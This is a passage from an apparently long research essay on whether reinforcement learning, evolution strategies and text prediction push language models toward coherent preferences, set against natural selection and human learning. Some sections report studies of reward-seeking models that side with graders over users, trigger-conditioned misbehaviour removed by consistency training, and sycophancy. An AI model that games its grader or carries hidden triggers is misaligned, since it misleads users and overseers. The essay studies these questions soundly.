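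Attempts have become very long. Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and reports that a single attempt at a hard mathematics problem can exceed 30,000 tokens. An agent that uses tools may take more than 100 turns and produce half a million tokens. One wrong action on the third turn then causes dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty.

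A widely used version of the policy gradient is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek developed. As *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) sets out, the program samples several answers to the same question and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token in a right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight answers get the same reward, the group provides no signal, which makes nearly certain habits especially hard to correct. A fruit trader that follows each of its habits with probability 0.999 would lose in all eight attempts about 98% of the time, and would get no signal from those groups.

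### How many bits does a score carry?

Information theory puts a limit on what one pass/fail result can convey. If the model passes with probability p, the average information is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50%, and falls to 0.08 bits when p is 1%, because failure is then almost certain. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the one-bit limit to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose 5.3 million training attempts could have supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

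One attempt therefore provides about as much information as Yudkowsky estimates for one generation of mammals. Reinforcement learning is still much faster, since 5.3 million human generations would take more than 130 million years. But the claim about a thousand batches of text does not apply to a thousand scored attempts, which provide at most a thousand bits.

Experiments fit the idea that reinforcement learning needs little room to store what it learns. Thinking Machines froze a model with 8 billion parameters and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, with about 3 million. On mathematics problems, the adapter did as well as reinforcement learning on the entire model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the stored information more directly. At the same accuracy, supervised training, which shows the model the right answer, stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000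 training examples, only about three times the 57 bits that GRPO stored. The one-bit limit applies to what GRPO can learn about answers the model does not produce, and a model can still store the answers it produces often.

A few bits of feedback may also be enough if they are relevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, and that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though it gives feedback on every token. The post attributes this to most of the bits in text prediction being irrelevant to the task, whereas a score for success measures only the task. It adds that so little feedback works only when the model is already close to the behaviour that earns the reward.

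Fixing a preference cycle may take very little information. Choosing which of three preferences to give up takes only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. So even a coarse reward could remove an inconsistency that has a single cause and clearly lowers the score. Removing an inconsistency takes more information if a model expresses it differently in thousands of situations and each needs its own correction.

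### Finer credit

Developers can divide the blame more precisely by rewarding each step, using people or another model to judge whether the step was sound. They can also train a value model, which predicts the final score from any point in the attempt. The change in its prediction after a decision estimates how much that decision helped or hurt.

For the fruit trader, an accurate value model would predict a score of −0.729 at the start, −0.81 after the first swap, −0.9 after the second and −1 after the third. The swaps get blame of 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1, and the greeting gets none. If the agent refuses the second swap, the prediction jumps from −0.81 to 0, and the refusal gets all the credit. A value model removes much of the noise from irrelevant decisions if its predictions are good.

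Developers can also replay an attempt. Zhang shows that if they restore the exact situation before a decision, try each option and continue in the same way, the average difference in score is an unbiased estimate of the decision's effect. Without the replay, they may not be able to tell whether an action helped, even with a record of the text, actions and results. Suppose an agent chooses A when a hidden condition holds and B when it doesn't, and always succeeds. A is better on average if it would have worked every time and B would have failed whenever the condition held. But A is worse on average if B would have worked every time and A would have failed whenever the condition didn't hold. The record is the same in both cases. Selection has no equivalent of a replay, because each forager lives only once.

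The published evidence suggests that such methods are common in research but have not replaced the single score. Zhang says that reinforcement learning for language models relies increasingly on outcome rewards. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO and the older proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the two predominant methods. *A Brief Overview* (2026) explains that PPO usually includes a value model, which GRPO leaves out to save memory and computing. The blog post on information says that value models have performed worse than GRPO-style training for language models. The leading AI companies usually don't publish details of this training, so their current practice may differ.

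Newer research tries to recover the missing detail. *VETTA* (2026) trains separate value estimates for an agent's turns and for the tokens within each turn. The turn's estimate sets the average credit, and the token estimates adjust credit around it. *ToolOPD* (2026) keeps GRPO but adds guidance from a teacher model that takes the outcome into account. If methods like these become standard, feedback in reinforcement learning will be more like feedback on individual trades.

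### Training without gradients

Some language-model training now uses a method that resembles evolution. In an evolution strategy, or ES, a program adds random noise to all of a model's parameters, producing a population of slightly different models. It scores each one, then updates the original model:

new parameters = old parameters + α × average of (Zᵢ × εᵢ).

Here εᵢ is the noise in the i-th model, Zᵢ is that model's score relative to the rest of the population, and α sets the size of the step. The program never calculates a gradient by backpropagation, and each model contributes a single number.

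Qiu and colleagues applied this to every parameter in models of up to 8 billion parameters, using a population of 30. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for models with at most a few million parameters. The test task, Countdown, asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 10.0% before training, 32.5% after the best PPO or GRPO run, and 60.5% after ES. Across seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the best GRPO setting and 17.9 for PPO. ES usually matched the accuracy of PPO and GRPO with less than a fifth as many scored attempts.

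This seriously challenges the view that trial and error is too blunt to tune a large mind, and it seems to conflict with the calculation that 30 random changes are almost useless in a billion dimensions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a small number of independent directions may matter when a developer adapts a model that has already learned a great deal. If that number were 1,000, the cosine for a population of 30 would be about 0.17, which is rough but usable. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that larger models needed smaller populations, the opposite of what their parameter counts would lead us to expect. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, improved results on two tasks with a population of only two, after turning off the step that rescales the scores.

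Later comparisons favour ES less clearly. Ba and colleagues gave ES and GRPO the same amount of compute, using a population of 32 for ES and groups of eight answers for GRPO. On average, GRPO did more to raise the chance that a single answer was right. ES did better when the model had 16 or 32 tries, apparently because GRPO had narrowed the range of answers the model gave. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also studies how much of the range of solutions ES preserves. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) contrasts how the two methods change a model's parameters even when their accuracy is similar.

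ES changes parameters imprecisely. Ba and colleagues found that it moved parameters throughout the model, although a small subset of the larger changes accounted for the improvement. Most of the other changes were random, like genetic drift among variants that hardly affect fitness. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) warns that models trained this way can lose abilities they had before. Ba and colleagues found that models largely kept those abilities under suitable settings, and think that overfitting to small training sets better explains the earlier losses.

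ES is also less like natural selection than its name suggests. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) found that in two language models and a small image classifier, the noisy offspring performed worse than their parent for nearly all of training, while the parent kept improving. A program that copied only offspring fitter than the parent would have had almost nothing to copy. ES can still improve the parent because some offspring are less damaged than others. The differences between their scores indicate a useful direction, and averaging reduces the random damage, so ES roughly estimates a gradient.

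Three conditions in these experiments were absent from human evolution. Backpropagation had already trained the models on enormous amounts of text. Qiu and colleagues also had the models choose their words without randomness, so any difference in score came from the parameters. And each update used every offspring's score, including the low ones. The results show that coarse feedback can guide billions of parameters when someone controls the noise and starts from a capable model. They are weaker evidence that natural selection could have done the same for a forager's preferences, when luck affected every life.

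### Is selection a kind of gradient descent?

If mutation and selection amount to gradient descent, the human precedent might still hold despite the difference in method. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved a result of this kind in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. Their procedure changes every parameter of a network by a small random amount with standard deviation σ. It always accepts a change that lowers the loss, and it accepts one that raises the loss by ΔU with probability e^(−βΔU), where β controls how strict the test is.

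For every random change, the opposite change is equally likely. One of the two usually points downhill, and the procedure accepts that one slightly more often. When the changes are very small, the average movement per trial is

−(βσ²/2) × gradient,

which is a step of gradient descent. The procedure needs no population, only one network and its mutated copy.

This average is very noisy, whereas a gradient step moves in the right direction at once. Each accepted trial also moves every parameter at random, typically by about σ. For a parameter with derivative g, the correction exceeds the noise only after about 4/(βσg)² trials. If a typical mutation to that parameter alone changes the chance of acceptance by about 1%, that is 40,000 trials. The correspondence becomes exact only as mutations shrink towards zero, and the number of trials needed then grows without limit.

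Some people who compare evolution with AI training extend the argument to natural selection. They assume tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction, a fixed relation between genes and fitness, and, for a whole population, sexual reproduction that eventually mixes everyone's genes. Under these assumptions, selection also moves a genome along the fitness gradient on average. Critics reply that this similarity is too weak to count as equivalence, because the noise and the rule that sets the size of each step are different. They add that the result is almost inevitable. When a search only compares nearby points in a smooth landscape, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so the search's average movement must depend on the slope. By that standard, nearly every training method is the same, yet engineers choose carefully between them because some are much faster.

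The assumptions also leave out much of biology. A gene's fitness depends on a changing environment and on what other organisms do, and populations split into species. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, with interacting populations or changing network structures, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, objects that the comparison is at the wrong level, because selection shapes how a brain learns, while gradient descent is the learning itself. AI developers sometimes use both. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 8 or 16 parallel training runs, replaces weaker ones with stronger ones and mutates their settings.

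Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, treats natural selection as a learning algorithm whose parameters are the connections that regulate genes. Very large artificial networks often generalize better than smaller ones, so Frank predicts that organisms with more complex gene regulation find more general solutions. If so, selection might have improved many decisions through one general mechanism, without needing a separate mutation to fix each inconsistency. The article presents no new data and does not discuss coherence.

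The proof supports part of DragonGod's view that selection and gradient descent are the same kind of search. Both tend to favour small changes that improve results, so if a more coherent mind does better and small improvements lead to it, both will tend to move towards it. But the argument from the human precedent is about how far selection got in the time it had, which depends on the speed and noise of the search. The two processes can differ enormously in both, even if their average direction is the same.

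## Does ordinary training penalize incoherence at all?

How strongly training pushes a model toward coherence depends on what developers score. Gradient descent weakened the fruit trader's habits only because the loss included the trading fees. If a developer's scoring leaves out the harm an inconsistency does, backpropagation has no error to trace back to it, however precise the method is.

Yudkowsky expects ordinary scoring to catch a good deal of incoherence. David Udell's *Agency and Coherence* quotes a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in which Yudkowsky describes an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, swaps that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. The agent ends up an apple short, so the "outer optimizer", the process that trains it, will tend to remove the habit. Yudkowsky thinks many such small corrections add up,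 and he compares them to the steps of an argument in arithmetic. If each step is valid, the conclusion is true of the numbers, even though nobody checked it against all of them. Likewise, an agent whose small decisions fit together would behave roughly as if it had a utility function, even if no mechanism enforced one throughout.

Udell imagines a population of simple replicators with random reflexes, in which selection favours those that don't go round in circles. At first, an incoherent replicator loses out only when its surroundings happen to contain the right trap. The pressure increases once coherent agents have spread, because they can exploit the rest by setting traps on purpose. Udell points out that developers mostly train models alone, without rivals that exploit their mistakes, so the pressure on models is gentler. He still expects it to add up over enough training.

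One commenter replies that coherence may slow an agent down. Suppose a careful agent takes 1 unit of time per step and never slips, while a careless one takes 0.99 units and slips on 1% of steps, and a single slip ruins the attempt. In a race, the careless agent wins whenever it avoids slipping, which is more likely than not for tasks of up to 68 steps. But if training rewards the number of tasks completed per unit of time, the careful agent does better on any task of two steps or more. On a task of n steps, it completes 1/n tasks per unit of time, while the careless agent completes 0.99ⁿ/(0.99n) on average.

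### Waste within one attempt

Ordinary training treats incoherence within a single attempt very differently from incoherence across contexts. Yudkowsky's apple trader makes its whole mistake in one attempt, so a single score can cover it. Cross-context incoherence means giving conflicting answers in separate conversations or to different wordings of a question, though each looks reasonable alone.

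Within an attempt, outcome reward penalizes any step that makes failure more likely. If each step has a 1% chance of derailing the attempt, and the agent never recovers, the chance of success after n steps is 0.99ⁿ. Halving the error rate helps by an amount that depends on the length of the task:

| Steps | Success with 1% errors | Success with 0.5% errors | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
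| 20 | 82% | 90% | 8.7 |
| 69 | 50% | 71% | 20.8 |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 23.3 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 7.5 |

Longer tasks therefore give a stronger reason to remove small errors, but only up to a point. At 500 steps and a 1% error rate per step, about 95% of GRPO groups would have all eight attempts fail, and those groups would provide no training signal. A developer can avoid this by starting with shorter tasks or by scoring intermediate steps.

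The calculation probably overstates the penalty, since real agents can notice and correct mistakes. It also covers every kind of error, including forgotten instructions and misread files. Training that removes those errors makes an agent more reliable without making its preferences more consistent.

A pass/fail score also fails to penalize waste that doesn't change the result. If the apple trader's task is to finish the week with at least three apples, it passes with four and gets the same reward as an agent that kept all five. Subtracting a little reward for each trade, or for time taken, would restore the penalty. Developers who want cheap, fast agents have reason to add such deductions even if they don't care about coherence.

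### Conflicts between separate answers

Cross-context incoherence is harder to penalize because the conflict is not in any one answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the standard training objectives score each answer separately. Supervised training maximizes

Σ log p(y | x),

the total log-probability of the desired answers y to the inputs x. Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected total of reward(x, y). Every term in either sum contains one input and one answer. Suppose a model answers C to a plain question, but answers B when the user mentions that she thinks it is B. A developer who scores the two conversations separately may mark one of the answers wrong, but no part of the loss measures the disagreement between them. To measure it, Pres and colleagues propose adding a function

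φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂),

which in its simplest form is 0 if the two answers are consistent and −1 if they conflict.

Scoring answers separately can still create some pressure toward coherence, because two true answers never contradict each other. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, squares the difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Whether or not it rains, the agent that gives both rain and no rain a probability of 60% gets a total of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while giving each 50% would get it 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses an extension of an older theorem which implies that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower Brier score in every possible case.

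But the Brier score penalizes inaccuracy, with no separate penalty for probabilities that conflict. Suppose it rains half the time and another agent gives coherent probabilities of 60% for rain and 40% for no rain. Its total error is 0.32 when it rains and 0.72 when it doesn't. That averages 0.52, the same as for the agent that anyone can Dutch-book.

Pres and colleagues accept that scoring answers one at a time may produce consistency if the model is large enough, the process that generated the data has regularities, and there are enough examples to cover the relevant situations. They doubt that more data will be enough, because developers have nearly used up the text they can easily get and models still change their answers to please users.

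### Two authors and one model

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict what people wrote. People disagree, so the argument that true answers cannot conflict does not apply to this stage. Dragonevskiy shows with a simple example that a perfect predictor of such text would be incoherent across contexts.

Two authors write equal amounts. Each is perfectly consistent, but one always asserts a certain claim and the other always denies it. The first uses a formal style 80% of the time and a casual one otherwise, and the second does the reverse. The correlation between style and author, ρ, is then 0.6. When the text is formal, the author is the first one with probability

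(1 + ρ)/2 = 0.8,

so a perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8. When the text is casual, it gives (1 − ρ)/2 = 0.2. A bettor who treats these numbers as prices can sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, for 80 cents, by asking in the formal style. The bettor then asks in the casual style and buys an identical ticket for 20 cents. The two tickets cancel out, so the bettor keeps 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

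Training would actively produce this inconsistency. A model that gave the claim a probability of 0.5 in both styles would be coherent, and its average loss on the claim would be 1 bit. The perfect predictor's average loss is only

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

Gradient descent would therefore move the coherent model towards the incoherent one, and a larger model or more text from the same two authors would only bring it closer.

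It is rational for a predictor to take style into account, because style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but argues that the evidence disappears when a company deploys the model to answer questions. Users choose how to phrase a question, and their phrasing isn't evidence about whether the claim is true. The model is required to assign equal probabilities only to wordings that the deployer has declared equivalent, and it can't learn from text prediction which wordings those are.

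Whether a text predictor is incoherent depends on what its probabilities are about. Someone can expect one newspaper to praise a tax and another to condemn it without contradicting herself, but she would contradict herself if she bet on whether the tax will raise money at odds that depended on which newspaper she had open. A pure text predictor is like someone forecasting what each newspaper will print, while an assistant whose users take its probabilities as its own judgement is like someone betting on the tax. Others can therefore exploit a model trained only to predict text if it serves as an agent without further training.

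The theorem covers only the exact optimum of text prediction, and developers train models further after that stage. It does not show that the inconsistency must survive later training. Dragonevskiy found exploitable differences between question formats in small models that had already been through instruction training, but that result fits other explanations too.

### Penalizing incoherence directly

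A developer who wants coherence can add it to the loss. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, derives suitable penalties from theorems in economics and probability, and they need no answer key. The first uses the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. The penalty is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee:

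L(p) = max over bets b of min over states ω of Σ bᵢ × (1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in state ω and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the amount bet on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. The last condition caps the total stake. Against the agent that assigns 60% to both rain and no rain, the bettor does best by selling half a ticket on each. The bettor collects 60 cents and pays out 50, so L = 0.1. Finding L is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and L is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

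The second penalty applies to preferences and comes from a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 on Monday, and a model with $10 buys two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it spends $10 on four apples and two pears. On each day it could have bought the other day's basket for $8. Its Monday choice therefore implies that it prefers the Monday basket, and its Tuesday choice implies the opposite, so no sensible utility function fits both. Afriat's index is the fraction to which the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Here they must shrink from $10 to $8, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A third penalty tests whether beliefs and preferences fit together in choices under uncertainty.

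Andrews recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing its consistency within that role, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. This avoids penalizing legitimate role-play but misses some conflicts that a user could exploit by changing the role. Computation also limits testing, because no known method can efficiently decide in every case whether a large set of logically related probabilities is coherent (the problem is NP-complete). Dragonevskiy therefore considers bettors who can combine only a few claims at a time, which makes the check manageable but guarantees coherence only within small groups of claims.

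Consistency training takes a simpler approach. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used questions in which the user says she favours a wrong answer. In one method, the model answers the plain question and is then trained to give the same response when the user's opinion is included. The other method trains the model's internal activations to match those from the plain question. To see how much matching could achieve, they first copied the activations from the plain question into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, without training it. The model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations at only one layer raised the rate to 65%.

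Both training methods made Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to follow the user's opinion. The first method didn't lower any model's score on a broad knowledge test, and it slightly raised the scores of two. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to three models that misbehaved only when a particular instruction was present, and reduced the misbehaviour to nearly zero. Methods that matched internal states were less dependable. All three were used to stop a Gemma model from becoming distressed after repeated rejection, and all three made the distress worse.

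These methods make a model's answers agree with each other, but they do not determine which answer it settles on. If it answers the plain question badly, it learns to answer other versions of the question badly too. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy's own experiments show how a model can become coherent without becoming more accurate. He trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on true facts, and in half the runs he added the guaranteed profit of an opposing bettor to the loss. When the bettor uses a claim and its negation, the profit per unit staked is

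|p(claim) + p(negation) − 1| / 2.

When the bettor uses the same claim in two question formats, its profit is half the difference between the probabilities the model gives in each. On claims the model had not trained on, the median profit from negations started at 0.237. It fell to 0.003 after training with the bettor included in the loss, and rose to 0.331 after training without the bettor.

However, two of the four runs with the bettor collapsed, and the models' accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 50%. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but no longer matched the facts. Neither kind of model loses money to the bettor, just as the fruit trader loses nothing once it refuses every trade.

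He then added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth he knew, gave the bettor's profit less weight, and kept the best checkpoint from each run. Eight of ten runs now stayed healthy. Average profit from differences between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 for training on facts alone, and accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 85% and 83%. With the Brier penalty but no bettor, median profit from negations was 0.118, compared with 0.282 for training on facts alone, but profit from differences between formats was still 0.137. So scoring single answers for truth helped with negation but did not measurably reduce conflicts between formats. This is good evidence for the distinction that Pres and colleagues draw, although it comes from one small model and text built from templates.

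Another experiment replaced the hand-written bettor with a small neural network. Half the bets were unlabeled decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The network learned to put 75% of its money on the real opportunities, and the Qwen model became about as coherent as it had with the hand-written bettor. This is a small-scale version of the setting Udell describes, in which other agents look for mistakes to exploit. Training with the network was less stable, however. When Dragonevskiy tried the hand-written bettor on a model with 7 billion parameters, one run in four also collapsed until he adjusted the penalty weights.

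### Gains that nobody aimed for

Coherence can also improve when developers train for something else. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3-8B better at forecasting real events, then ran ten consistency checks on its probabilities. The reward did not target consistency, but a measure of how much a trader could exploit the inconsistencies fell by 15% overall. It fell by 75% on questions that join two events with "and", by 67% where one event implies another, and by 33% on paraphrases. But the model became less consistent about an event and its negation, and a second measure, which allows more for noise, improved by only 4%.

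Real events cannot contradict each other, so forecasts that match them more closely will often be more consistent with each other, but not reliably. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training on facts alone made the Qwen model easier to exploit on chains such as "A is higher than B, and B is higher than C". The average profit from exploiting it rose from 0.0036 to 0.020, which is small but more than five times the original level. Fact training may have increased the model's confidence faster than its accuracy.

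*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how a trait can spread when no reward mentions it. It applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe selection:

change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness.

Suppose half of an agent's attempts involve keeping a budget, and 60% of those succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. If training copied only the successful attempts, the share with a budget would rise from 50% to 60%. That increase of 0.1 is the covariance between keeping a budget and succeeding (0.05) divided by the overall success rate (0.5). In the study's toy experiment, a trait that had no effect on reward rose when it was positively correlated with a quality that affected reward, and fell when the correlation was negative. A trait that none of the available actions displayed could not change.

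Coherence across contexts does not spread easily in this way because no single attempt shows it. A model's forecast on one question can be consistent or inconsistent only with its other forecasts. Coherence between answers can rise only through a habit that appears in single attempts, such as working out each forecast from the same base rates. If training rewards that habit, the answers become more consistent, but only on questions where the model uses it.

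### Varied training

Training on many kinds of task could encourage such general habits. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attempts in one environment. A trick that works only there and a strategy that works everywhere both get 1,000 chances to earn reward. If the developer instead spreads the attempts evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets ten chances, while the general strategy still gets 1,000.

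This is coherence pressure if the general strategy is a consistent way of choosing and inconsistent choices lose reward. A habit of comparing every option on one scale might help an agent buy supplies, schedule meetings and divide computing time. Varied training would reinforce that habit in all three settings, while a separate rule for each would be reinforced much less often. But a strategy can also be general for other reasons. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a toy model of the same effect, gives the example of arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere but doesn't change an agent's goals.

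Of the general strategies, van der Weij and colleagues worry most about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader wants and provides it. In the toy model, reward-seeking comes to dominate when training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first. The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of OpenAI's o3 model sided more with the grader when the grader's wishes conflicted with those of users or developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

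A reward-seeking model could give conflicting answers even if it had a single goal in every context, which is the kind of coherence that makes corrigibility difficult. If one grader favours a claim and another rejects it, the model earns the most reward by agreeing with each. A bettor who can imitate both graders could then profit by buying a bet on the claim from the model at a low price and selling it back at a higher one.

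## Is evolution the right comparison, or is it learning within a lifetime?

A child learns which foods it likes, whom to trust and how to bargain without any change in its genes. The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes argue that AI training resembles this kind of learning more than it resembles natural selection. If they are right, the bluntness of natural selection is no longer a reason to dismiss human incoherence, because brains get feedback all day for decades and adults still make conflicting choices.

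### The genome as code

Selection can shape preferences only through the genes that specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares this with an AI that learns to play Pac-Man:

| Human | Pac-Man AI |
|---|---|
| Genome | Program code for training and running the agent |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the agent |
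| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

Natural selection is missing from the table because the engineers who write the code have taken its place.

Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, also compares gradient descent to learning within a lifetime, because both change a mind directly. There is also more evidence about learning, since billions of people have each learned in somewhat different circumstances, whereas the human species evolved once, and researchers can run experiments on learning today. Pope gave about 60% of the weight to human learning and 4% to human evolution when predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training objective. He later shifted much of the weight towards results from machine learning.

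One of Pope's arguments doesn't apply to coherence. He says selection could not have made people value reproductive success as such, because no ancestral human had the concept and selection cannot act on a trait that never varies. But foragers could lose food through a preference cycle, and some could be slightly less prone to it than others, without having any concept of coherence.

### A billion updates per generation

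Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes what happens in each generation of an animal species:

- A new generation starts life with its parents' genes.
- Its members learn throughout their lives, taking many billions of learning steps between them.
- They die, and their learning dies with them.
- Differences in reproductive success slightly change the mix of genes.

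If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates while selection takes one step. Humans, unlike other animals, pass on some of their learning through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives, Pope calculates, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one step of selection, which nobody has measured.

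Pope was arguing against the "sharp left turn", a forecast that AI abilities will suddenly become very general while the methods that kept AI under control stop working. He wasn't writing about coherence, but his numbers are a problem for the view that frequent correction is enough to produce it. An AI training run that reads 10 trillion tokens in batches of 10 million makes a million updates. Pope estimates that a 20-year-old has had more than a thousand times as many.

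Pope is a leading researcher in shard theory, an approach to AI alignment that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning. Filan (2023) introduces an interview with him by asking whether superhuman AI will be a ruthlessly coherent optimizer or a mixture of desires that different contexts activate. Human adults look more like the mixture, as DragonGod also argued. If lifetime learning is the right comparison, this is better evidence about AI than anything natural selection failed to do, because lifetime learning changes preferences directly and often.

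### Dopamine prediction errors

Much of the brain's feedback concerns the difference between what it expected and what it got. In experiments by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues, monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and their firing dipped if the juice failed to come. This pattern resembles the prediction error in reinforcement learning,

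δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward just received, V is the reward expected from a situation onwards, and γ gives slightly less weight to later rewards. The learner then raises V(now) by a fraction of δ. If the juice is worth 1 and the fraction is 0.1, the signal's value rises from 0 to 0.1 after one trial, to 0.19 after two, and to about 0.9 after 22. A negative error lowers the value.

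A learner that stored one such value for each fruit and always chose the fruit with the highest value would rank them all on a single scale, so its preferences could not form a cycle. A cycle is possible only if a fruit's value depends on something else, such as which other fruits are on offer.

Learning can make people's choices depend on which options they first saw together. In *Two sides of the same coin*, Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) had people learn about options in pairs. In one pair, one option paid 10 points 75% of the time and the other paid 10 points 25% of the time. Another pair had the same odds but paid only 1 point. People then chose between the worse option from the rich pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better option from the poor pair, worth 0.75. They often chose the second. They seem to have learned how well each option did against its partner, and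 making the original task easier made the mistake more common. Frequent feedback taught people this inconsistency because the learning phase never penalized it. Training that scores a model's answers separately also doesn't directly penalize inconsistencies between them.

### What a brain's training lacks

Pope and Byrnes may give learning too large a role. In a reply to CuriousApe11, Byrnes acknowledges a rival school that considers lifetime learning less important. He associates it with the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to it than he is. If genes largely fix how people compare options, practice may change little, and the limits of natural selection again help to explain human incoherence.

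Those limits matter even if Byrnes is right about learning. In his account, one part of the brain learns while another calculates the rewards, and natural selection shaped both. If the reward circuits favour sugar in one setting and restraint in another, without a common scale for comparing them, even an excellent learner could acquire conflicting preferences. An AI developer can make the same mistake when writing a reward function, but can rewrite it within hours.

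The brain may also assign credit much less precisely than backpropagation does. Dopamine neurons send broadly similar signals to large areas, which can strengthen recently active connections that had nothing to do with the reward. A policy gradient also spreads blame widely, but backpropagation then traces it exactly, and neuroscientists know of no mechanism in the brain that does this as well. *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap et al., 2020) argues that feedback connections in the cortex could approximate backpropagation. If the approximation is close, this difference in precision explains less of human incoherence.

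Most of a brain's updates have nothing to do with coherence. Suppose a person loses something noticeable to a preference cycle once a month between the ages of 15 and 65. That makes 600 lessons among some 3 billion updates, and many of the losses will come long after the choices that caused them. The fruit trader needed between nine and 9,000 scored attempts, depending on how many irrelevant decisions shared a parameter with the bad habit, so 600 lessons could be ample or far too few.

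Fifteen people would collect 9,000 lessons between them, but no one brain would learn from them all. AI training can combine the results of thousands of parallel attempts in one set of parameters. This is an advantage only if the training score counts the losses from incoherent choices, which ordinary training often leaves out. Human incoherence is therefore weak evidence about a model that training penalizes for thousands of cycles of choices that leave it worse off, though it is considerably better evidence about a model that seldom meets one.

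A lifetime could also correspond to a single conversation. A language model can learn from the text in front of it, but its parameters usually don't change, so the learning disappears when the conversation ends. Long chains of reasoning strengthen this resemblance. Charlie Steiner, another respondent to CuriousApe11, suggests that evolution may be the better analogy for future systems that do a lot of learning about how to learn. But training can score individual steps in a chain of reasoning and update the model accordingly, while selection cannot copy what an animal learned into its genes.

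### Can an expected outcome still be evidence?

Pope concludes in his 2023 essay that if we understand what caused humanity's sudden rise, and AI development lacks that cause, then evolution is no evidence about the pace of AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replies that this standard would rule out almost every historical comparison. He argues that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, that would surely change our expectations about AI, so what actually happened must also be evidence.

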